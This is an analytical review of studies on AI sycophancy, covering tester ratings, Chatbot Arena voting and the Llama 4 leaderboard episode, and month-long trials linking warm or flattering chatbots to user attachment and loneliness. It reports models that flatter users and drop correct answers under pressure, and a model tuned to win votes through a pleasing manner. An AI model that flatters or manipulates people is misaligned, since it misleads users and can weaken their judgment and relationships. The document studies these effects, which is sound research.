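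People seem to have judged bias as if their own view were neutral. This would make "Did the model seem biased?" a poor question for early testers, since they would mostly complain about the version that disagreed with them. However, the chatbots that disagreed were meant to challenge people, so some of the bias people perceived may have been real.

Only half of the small group in *Invisible Saboteurs* noticed that the study's two chatbots differed. Together with the results on objectivity and bias, this suggests that people notice flattery only some of the time. Researchers would learn more by asking participants directly whether a chatbot had agreed with them too much.

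### Flattery beyond the usual level

The preference for agreeable models seems to change when the alternative is an ordinary chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective persona was instructed to judge claims on their merits, point out faulty reasoning and remain respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was supportive and criticised only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy.

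The researchers first checked that the personas behaved as intended. In one test, a user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. By the end, the objective persona was correct 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7 percent and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7 percent. The baseline was already fairly sycophantic. It validated users in 78 percent of responses about social situations, compared with 50 percent for the objective persona and 94 percent for both sycophantic ones.

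Then 200 people, recruited through the paid research platform Prolific, each discussed with one persona whether social media companies should moderate more strictly, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective persona well below the baseline for respect (by 0.78 points after statistical adjustment), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). But they rated neither sycophantic persona significantly higher than the baseline on any of these.

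So people penalised candour but did not reward extra flattery. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results, because a model that tells people they behaved badly differs more from the usual chatbot than one that tells them they behaved well. It also agrees with *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which people slightly disliked extra sycophancy.

Naveed and Fain's result doesn't rule out a small preference for extra flattery. With about 50 people per persona, differences of less than a quarter of a point would have been hard to detect. Participants also rated their satisfaction with the baseline 4.41 out of 5 on average, which left little room for higher ratings.

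The lack of a difference is worrying for an early-access programme because developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor. If the predecessor is already rather flattering and the new model flatters more, testers' ratings might not change. The hard-sycophantic persona abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure, yet people trusted it about as much as the baseline.

Participants had little chance to find out how unreliable the model was. The conversations averaged 3.4 exchanges, and a question such as whether to ban plastics has no correct answer that participants could catch the model giving up to agree with them. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they could not tell whether people would accept wrong answers in return for agreement. Their instructions changed the personas' manner as well as their willingness to agree, so some participants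 may have been happy to hear objections but disliked how the objective persona put them.

The objective persona may also have received low ratings because it made people less sure of their opinions. Participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 percent with the baseline, though the evidence for differences among the personas was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Losing confidence can be unpleasant even when it is a good result of a conversation.

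In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about a noisy neighbour. They got feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. Those who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 words for the rest. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The tasks were easy, which may be why flattery did no visible harm. A tester who tried a sycophantic model on routine emails would therefore have had no bad result to report.

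### Reddit users who noticed

People detect sycophancy outside experiments too. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, dating from July to December 2025. They found this material by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so it cannot show what share of users notice sycophancy, but it does show how some people noticed it and what they did next.

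Besides running the deliberate tests described earlier, users noticed flattery through stock phrases, such as praise for a "beautiful" question about programming. Others knew how good their own work was and saw that the praise didn't fit. Some caught ChatGPT reversing its position when they reworded a question. Most of these methods require either expertise or repeated use, and testers in a short trial on unfamiliar topics would have little of either.

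Experienced users can still be wrong. One user recalled that the April version of GPT-4o had been objective and that later versions had become too agreeable. But OpenAI released HH that April, and apparently did not replace the restored GPT-4o before August. The user may have been thinking of early April, before HH, or may have become more sensitive to flattery while the model stayed the same. A developer who receives such a report has to work out whether the model or the tester has changed.

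Even people discussing sycophancy disagreed about it. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.46 percent of the discussion expressed serious concern about it, while 9.96 percent expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. These figures are approximate because they come from counting words from prepared lists, a method that can easily count a sarcastic "brilliant" as sincere.

Some users who approved of the model's flattery recognised it and had reasons for wanting it. One who claimed to work in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. Another compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", an established principle in psychotherapy. Training such users to spot flattery would not make them object to it, and they aren't obviously wrong in every case.

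Users who disliked the flattery often found ways to avoid it. One learned to skip the compliments and start reading where the content began. About 8 percent of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic, and some people switched to a rival. If early-access testers did the same, the developer would lose the observers most sensitive to flattery. A tester who turned the flattery off on the first day would spend the rest of the trial using a model that the public won't get.

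At least one user recognized the flattery only when it became widely known that ChatGPT was a people-pleaser. This user had been convinced that a project would succeed, but lost that confidence and said the discovery destroyed any motivation to continue.

### Paid participants and volunteers

Most people in these experiments did not choose the model they used. Participants on Prolific sign up for paid studies, but the researchers decide which chatbot they get. Someone who earns $4 for a 20-minute survey may have no interest in the product. An early-access tester, by contrast, has usually asked for the new model, may have waited for it, and may hope to be invited again.

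Paid participants are therefore reasonable stand-ins for people in general, at least for Americans in short conversations, but poor ones for enthusiasts. They also lack some advantages of enthusiasts, who may know the previous model well and will use the new one for their own work. Enthusiasts may also have been told to look for faults, whereas Cheng and colleagues told participants about the manipulation only afterwards.

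The live experiment also differed from early-access testing in how it selected people. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881, mostly or entirely because they could not recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples. The researchers then had everyone who remained talk to the chatbot about the conflict they recalled. This guaranteed that participants encountered the trait, but early-access testers don't have to bring up a quarrel and might not encounter it.

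Cheng and colleagues found that a positive attitude to AI did not significantly change how much people preferred the sycophantic responses. This is the best evidence in these experiments against the hypothesis that enthusiasts are especially fond of flattery, but it is weaker than it looks. In the live experiment, participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 0.46 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). If half the participants had been enthusiasts, the difference between their preference and everyone else's would have had a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The experiment would probably have missed a difference of 0.3 points, such as enthusiasts favouring the sycophantic responses by 0.6 points and everyone else by 0.3.

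Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest to comparing volunteers with recruited judges. Besides the ratings that Sharma and colleagues had used, they examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose to take part, and judgments from Community Alignment, a project that recruited annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each group preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

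| | Anthropic's crowd workers | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| High-stakes conversations | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, the volunteers on Chatbot Arena liked agreement slightly less than Anthropic's paid crowd workers did. They liked it far more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, where a developer would want testers to object. If volunteering caused that difference, it would strongly support the hypothesis.

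A simpler explanation is that Chatbot Arena voters judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, while Anthropic's crowd workers were told to choose as if the requests were their own. A person who has really fallen out with his sister cares more about the verdict than someone pretending to have. The three groups also saw different prompts and models, and Community Alignment was designed to bring out diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the preference depends on who is asked, what examples they see and what kind of judgment they have to make, but these data cannot separate the effects of those three factors.

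None of these studies tested the central hypothesis directly by giving the same agreeable model to self-selected testers and to other users and comparing how much each group liked it. No other study appears to have done so either.

A company with an early-access programme could test the hypothesis fairly easily. It would offer access to volunteers and to a random sample of other users, then secretly give a randomly chosen half of each group a more flattering version of the model. If the hypothesis is right, the flattery would raise the volunteers' ratings more than the other users' ratings. Some of the randomly chosen users would decline the offer, so there would still be some self-selection in the second group, but its members would not have sought out the model. The company could also ask both groups whether the model had agreed with them too much, to find out whether the people who liked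 the flattery had noticed it.

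## Volunteer voters on Chatbot Arena

Since April 2023, volunteers have judged AI models on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, now Arena), a free public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Some of the models are unreleased, so visitors are sometimes early-access testers without knowing it. In April 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI released HH, visitors' votes put a Meta model that gave chatty, emoji-filled answers in second place.

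### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types any prompt and gets responses from two anonymous models. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so loyalty to a company should have little influence on the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same scoring scale.

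The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The operators choose the ratings that best fit all the votes, which lets them rank two models that were never paired with each other but were paired with some of the same models. A model rated 1400 should beat one rated 1300 about 64 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. With a gap of 20 points, the figure is only 53 percent.

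### Who votes

Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, but they did not base this on a survey. That description would also fit many of the people who apply for early access.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing pairs of fixed model versions. They could recognise returning voters only by network address. Just 6 percent of these addresses appeared over a month or more, while the most active 1 percent accounted for 22 percent of the votes.

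Voters became harder to please over time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 percent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among voters who were active for at least a month, so a change in who was voting cannot explain the trend. Harder prompts did not seem to explain it either. This supports the view that enthusiasts are demanding, and resembles the finding that experienced film reviewers rate more strictly.

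But voters who did pick a winner in 2024 chose the model that voters usually preferred as often at the end of the period as at the start. People therefore rejected more pairs of responses, with no sign that their preferences between responses had changed. Chen and colleagues did not have the text of the responses, so they could not check whether voters had become stricter about flattery in particular.

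The trend could mislead a company that keeps the same testers for a long time, because their ratings may fall even if the model stays the same. Including an old, unchanged model in the trial would show how much the testers' standards had risen.

Voters are reasonably good at judging facts. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 comparisons again, checking the responses against outside sources. The students agreed with the voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters' mistakes and missed factual errors. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison, probably longer than most visitors spend.

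### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena, but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". This was a different model, listed on the site as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The experimental model ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

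Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many people had noticed that Maverick behaved differently on the Arena than elsewhere. The Arena's operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, which they call battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the experimental version's responses as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version Meta released was more concise.

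In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They promised to update their policies and add the released version to the site. By 11 April, that version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

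The Arena did not explicitly forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled this one as experimental, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top". He added that the released version had no such tuning.

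Surge AI, a company that sells human judgments of AI responses, published an example in which the tuned model was asked the time and produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering. Surge AI also examined 500 of the Arena's votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one case, the winning response had made up a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticise free votes. Its result is also much worse than the Berkeley students', but they compared a strong model with two much weaker ones, which probably made the better response easier to identify.

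The fall from 2nd place to 32nd doesn't measure the effect of emojis, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. But Meta tuned a model to please these voters, and they ranked it far above the model without that tuning. A pleasing manner can evidently win over self-selected enthusiasts. No random sample of users voted on the same responses, so it is unknown whether enthusiasts are easier to win over than other people.

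Other enthusiasts exposed the difference between the versions. They could compare the released model with the Arena's and discuss what they found. A voter saw one or two responses from an unknown model and had only four buttons to choose from, none of which could flag a response as overdone.

### Testing many versions in private

Meta had tested other models on the voters besides Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main site and 16 on its leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Google had 10 on the main site. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

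A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, about ±20 points.

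That is correct, but developers can benefit from errors of that size by testing many versions. A margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10. If a developer submitted 27 identical models, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The operators estimated an advantage of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to 100 points, but the operators replied that this depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied.

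The operators also said that any developer could test several versions, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, they would mark the model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after its release. The advantage from luck disappears as new votes come in.

New votes would not correct for flattery, though. If one of 27 versions wins because it flatters people more, it will keep winning after its release, and the extra votes will make its high rating look more reliable. The operators argued that any sizeable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements" and that it is good for developers to find their best models. This is reasonable if voters prefer a version because it is more accurate or useful, but less reassuring if they prefer it for the reasons that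 users in OpenAI's A/B test may have preferred HH.

The published rankings also leave out most of the models volunteers disliked, because LMArena publishes results only for models that become publicly available. It had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by about its second anniversary. If voters rejected an especially flattering version in one of these tests, only LMArena and the model's developer would know.

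Developers can also train models on the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained one model with no Arena data and another with a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, the first model had a win rate of 23.5 percent and the second 49.9 percent. The Arena's operators pointed out that an AI judge scored this test, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. If it does, volunteers may be judging models already trained to match their preferences.

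### Adjusting for style and tone

In August 2024 the operators began trying to separate the content of a response from its appearance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience with it suggested. They added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

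P(A beats B) = σ(ξ_A − ξ_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …)

Each ξ is a model's strength, and σ converts the total into a probability, as in the analysis by Sharma and colleagues. Each d is a difference between the two responses, such as how much longer A's is or how many more headings it has, and each β is the weight voters give that difference. If voters favour length, the β for length captures that preference, and a long-winded model gets a lower ξ than it would without the adjustment.

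Length mattered much more than other formatting. The adjustment changed the ranking, but The Decoder reported that it moved the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth. Either the model was good in ways that the released version was not, or voters liked something about its manner that counting words and headings could not capture.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a later attempt to adjust the ranking for tone. The operators counted emojis and used a Gemini model to classify each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point rating lead. After the adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The operators cautioned that the very positive responses might also have been better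 in other ways.

Adjusting for cheerfulness does not adjust for flattery. The operators told the classifier to ignore the user's messages, so it could not judge whether a response agreed with the user. If Marek, the baker, pastes in his angry letter and the model calmly tells him that it is firm but fair, the classifier would rate the tone as neutral. A cheerful response that urges him to rewrite the letter would count as very positive, and the adjustment would penalise the more candid model. To adjust for agreement, the operators would have to compare each response with the user's view, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with an AI grader.

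Adjusting the ranking also does not change the votes, so a developer who trains a model on them will still push it towards whatever tone the voters liked.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The public can still use the site and vote for free. In October the company announced new funding at a valuation of $3.1 billion and introduced an alignment leaderboard. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the leaderboard focuses on whether models take actions that users did not request, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Falsely claiming to have finished a task is a form of deception, but a model could avoid all three behaviours and still flatter its users.

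### One prompt, one vote

About 86 percent of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed came after a single prompt. Chiang and colleagues had earlier reported an average of 1.3 turns per conversation. If that average still held, the longer conversations averaged about three turns. In the audit of ChatGPT from autumn 2025, GPT-4o's rapid escalation began at around the seventh turn, which very few Arena voters would have reached.

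The site draws a new pair of models for each battle, so even a regular visitor would not become a long-term user of any one model. Someone who votes every day for a month might meet the same model only a handful of times. Voters also judge advice before they act on it. If Marek prefers the response that approves of his letter, the Arena records his vote before his partner has read the letter.

Some flattery is obvious from a single response, as HH's was, and the Arena has an advantage over ordinary testing in detecting it because voters see two responses side by side. If one model calls Marek's letter fair and the other points out that it accuses his partner of theft without evidence, seeing both could help him recognise the first response as flattery. But the site asks which response he prefers, and he may still prefer the flattering one, as Arena voters often did in the data that Bhattacharjee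 and colleagues examined. If both models approve of the letter, Marek has no candid response to compare them with.

A developer could still use such votes to look for flattery, even if no voter objects to it. An AI grader could mark which response in each battle agreed more with the user, and the developer could check how much the new model's success depended on agreeing. Suppose the new model won 64 percent of battles when it was more agreeable than its opponent and 45 percent when it was less agreeable, while its predecessor won 55 and 50 percent. The new model would then deserve a closer look, even if it had a higher rating. This check could expose a model that wins votes by agreeing with people in its first response. The developer would need people who use the same model for longer to find one that starts agreeing only in its tenth response or after two weeks.

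## Trials that last weeks

Arena votes can't measure how using a model every day affects someone. OpenAI saw a possible sign of such an effect in 2024, when people testing GPT-4o's humanlike voice mode began talking to it as if it were a friend they were about to lose.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of the model's risks, quotes one remark from this early testing: "This is our last day together." OpenAI said such remarks seemed benign but called for research over longer periods and with more diverse users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that red-teamers also told the voice they would miss it.

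Some of these remarks may have been jokes or ordinary politeness, and OpenAI did not say how many there were. But although many of the speakers were there to look for faults, it was apparently OpenAI's staff who recognised the remarks as a possible sign of attachment. A company that read only its testers' fault reports could have missed the remarks.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being. One of the researchers described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a four-week trial.

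*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

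The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, even though people and chatbots behaved differently across them. So the trial found no evidence that the engaging voice was worse for people than plain text. But with about 327 people per mode, it would probably have missed a difference of less than roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Everyone also used a chatbot, so the trial could not show how a month with one differs from a month without one.

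People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted it more and found it more socially attractive tended to depend on it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

This link does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers assigned the mode and the topic but let people decide how long to talk. Suppose a participant becomes lonelier after her closest friend moves abroad in the second week, and she starts spending her free evenings with the chatbot. In the data she is a heavy user who got lonelier, just as she would be if the chatbot had drawn her away from her friend. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start would not distinguish the two cases, because the friend left later.

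### Two weeks without AI

To find out whether using AI causes loneliness, researchers have to control how much people use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants.

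Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also saw more people in person, and the gap in daily social interactions widened over the two weeks. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

Flattery may have had little to do with this. About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some wrote that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. A model could therefore reduce people's contact with each other without being especially warm or agreeable, and a tester checking its tone would find nothing wrong.

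The effect of stopping on loneliness did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day. If heavy use were making people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, so this finding makes a causal reading of the MIT result less likely. It doesn't rule one out, since the participants estimated their own time and most used AI for work.

The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Alternatively, people who signed up early may differ from those who came later. If so, the result may be relevant to the kind of person who volunteers for early access, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

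The study probably excluded the people most attached to AI, because participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested warmth directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant.

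Kirk and colleagues did not ask the model to be warm, because users can talk a model out of such an instruction. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text):

new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets the dose, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest. Sycophancy increased with warmth, though the two are different traits. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5.

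In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half discussed government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5 percent of them completed a follow-up survey about a month later.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. If both trends continued at these rates, the ratings would meet at about the 32nd conversation, in the seventh week. The warm versions never had a clear advantage in helpfulness.

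Ratings after a single conversation therefore overestimated how engaging people would later find a warm model. Developers typically train on such ratings, and OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback for the flattery in GPT-4o.

People liked the warm versions less over time but became sadder when their conversations ended. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. These ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe the opposite trends as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", a pattern also found in addiction.

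Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Attachment may have taken a month to form, or people may have become attached much sooner and noticed only when the end was near. The remarks about the voice mode also seem to have come as testing was ending. If the second explanation is right, a fairly short trial could reveal attachment, provided it ended by taking the model away and asking people how they felt.

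Exposure also seems to matter. At the end of each trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra, unpaid time. After a month, 44 percent accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice as high as after a single session. Warmth affected whether people chose to say goodbye only in the month-long trial, though the coldest version also drew many goodbyes. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or short trial, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

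In the month-long trial, 23 percent of participants showed what Kirk and colleagues called signals of dependency, meaning they liked the model less over time but grew sadder at parting from it. The figure includes anyone whose two trends ran in these directions, however slightly, even people who had a cold version. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. Warm versions combined with emotional topics produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with cold versions combined with politics.

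The five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, which had 149 participants, also found that attachment rose among people the researchers had encouraged to use AI for social and emotional conversations. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health and relationships, compared with playing word games.

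In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people liked the model most and became most attached to it when its warmth was moderate (λ = 0.5), and the warmest version put them off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28. Testers might therefore reject an overly affectionate model, as the public did with HH, and approve a milder one that leaves them more attached.

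### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies from early 2026. Those that needed a chatbot used a version of GPT-4o. Only Study 4 lasted longer than a single session.

| | Participants | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 228 | One survey, no chatbot | People wanted more emotional support and validation from someone close than from AI |
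| Study 2 | 391 | One conversation | The sycophantic AI gave more of both than a neutral one, but not better information |
| Study 3 | 592 | One conversation | After the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them |
| Study 4 | 1,364 | 12 sessions over three weeks | Users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions |
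| Study 5 | 500 | Three short conversations | 54.6 percent preferred the sycophantic AI to a neutral and a challenging one |

The neutral AI improves on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared approval with disapproval. The researchers created it by running each response through the model a second time to remove any validating language. Differences between the two versions should therefore reflect the effect of agreement rather than criticism.

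The evidence that human interaction feels more effortful comes from Study 3, where participants reported what they expected after one conversation. The effect was small (d = 0.18). Participants also felt they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Nobody checked whether they later talked to the friend, or whether that conversation took more effort.

In Study 4, the researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers had chosen because uncritical support could do harm. Average satisfaction with real social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

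The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to users comparing the people in their lives with the AI. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Another study, of 1,099 people, tested whether the AI had instead turned users against the person they were quarrelling with, but found no increase in how much users blamed that person after one conversation.

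By the end of Study 4, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. This shift appeared early and persisted. Over the three weeks they also felt increasingly understood by the AI, while their mood after conversations and their certainty in their views stayed flat or declined slightly.

This conflicts with the month-long British trial, in which people felt less understood by the AI each week, particularly by the warmer versions. The two trials used different models, and half of the British participants were discussing politics. People may also find it easier to keep feeling understood by a chatbot that agrees with them than by one that claims to have feelings. Developers can't assume that the effect of a model's warmth will either fade or grow over time.

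In Study 5, people exchanged three messages with each of three unlabeled AIs and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. If they had chosen at random, a third would have picked the sycophantic one. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than people who picked another AI to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice objective.

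Almost half of the participants preferred a less agreeable AI, so a liking for flattery is common but far from universal. Because they chose after a few minutes, the result doesn't show what they would have wanted after a month.

### Whether people noticed

At the end of Study 4, participants rated how much their AI had validated and challenged them, and the ratings differed between the versions as the researchers intended. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites Noshin and colleagues for the view that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens. People may well miss it in the moment and still describe it correctly when asked later.

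The effect on their relationships is much harder to notice. Suppose Marek, the baker, has spent three weeks telling a sycophantic model about his business partner. If he starts to enjoy dinner with his sister a little less, he will probably blame her or a long day at the bakery. A difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is visible in the averages of several hundred people, but one person wouldn't notice it in his own life.

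Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, and people used it only for technical problems. The button was meant for serious distress, so mild attachment was unlikely to make anyone press it. When asked afterwards, 93.2 percent of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. An early-access programme that relied on such a button and a satisfaction survey would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

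Participants also misjudged what the model was doing. Even when the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, they rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. A tester who liked a warm model might praise its memory, which would mislead the developer about why the tester liked it.

Zhao and colleagues collected responses from people who had gone two weeks without AI. Of these responses, 41.5 percent described better social interactions and 42.3 percent described little or no change. The participants knew they had given up AI and were asked about the effects, so the share who would have mentioned an improvement unprompted is probably lower.

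People's reports about their own use were not very reliable either. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported much less AI use than the one-day group. ChatGPT's usage data, which only about half of the original participants shared, showed no significant difference.

A chatbot can change people's behaviour even when their opinions of it barely change. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) is a long-term study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. An empathetic version tended to improve step counts, but participants' ratings hardly differed between versions. The researchers suggest that people may not have consciously noticed the empathy. The influence was useful in this case, but a model could presumably also steer people towards something worse without their noticing.

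### Volunteers in a long trial

Most of these trials recruited paid participants rather than keen volunteers. Study 4 offers some reassurance, because people who trusted AI advice more at the start were not significantly more affected by the sycophantic version. Kirk and colleagues sorted their participants into enthusiasts (56 percent) and sceptics by how humanlike they wanted AI to be. Their main results held after they adjusted for this, but the adjustment does not show whether the enthusiasts became more attached.

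Volunteers may also bring feelings about earlier chatbots. In the British sample, heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have turned to it for companionship or emotional support. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions as they used an ordinary chatbot for a month. Their feelings about their own companions strongly predicted their feelings about the new bot, and the two sets of feelings became more alike from the third week, which a two-week test would have missed. In a longer test, a developer might blame the new model for an attachment that its testers had brought with them.

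People also drop out of long trials, and those who leave may be the ones with complaints. Of the people who quit the exercise study, half had the least empathetic chatbot and 17 percent had the most empathetic, though these percentages could describe as few as six people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, but only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. It linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing people, but such a correction cannot recover what those people would have said about the chatbot.

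### How long a test would need to be

The measures moved at quite different speeds.

| Measure | Early result | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging warm versions seemed | 11 points ahead after one conversation | 4 points ahead after 20 | Kirk and colleagues |
| Mood after talking to warm versions | Better than with cold ones | Smaller advantage by week four | Kirk and colleagues |
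| Seeing the AI as a friend | Higher for warm versions within a week | Little further change | Kirk and colleagues |
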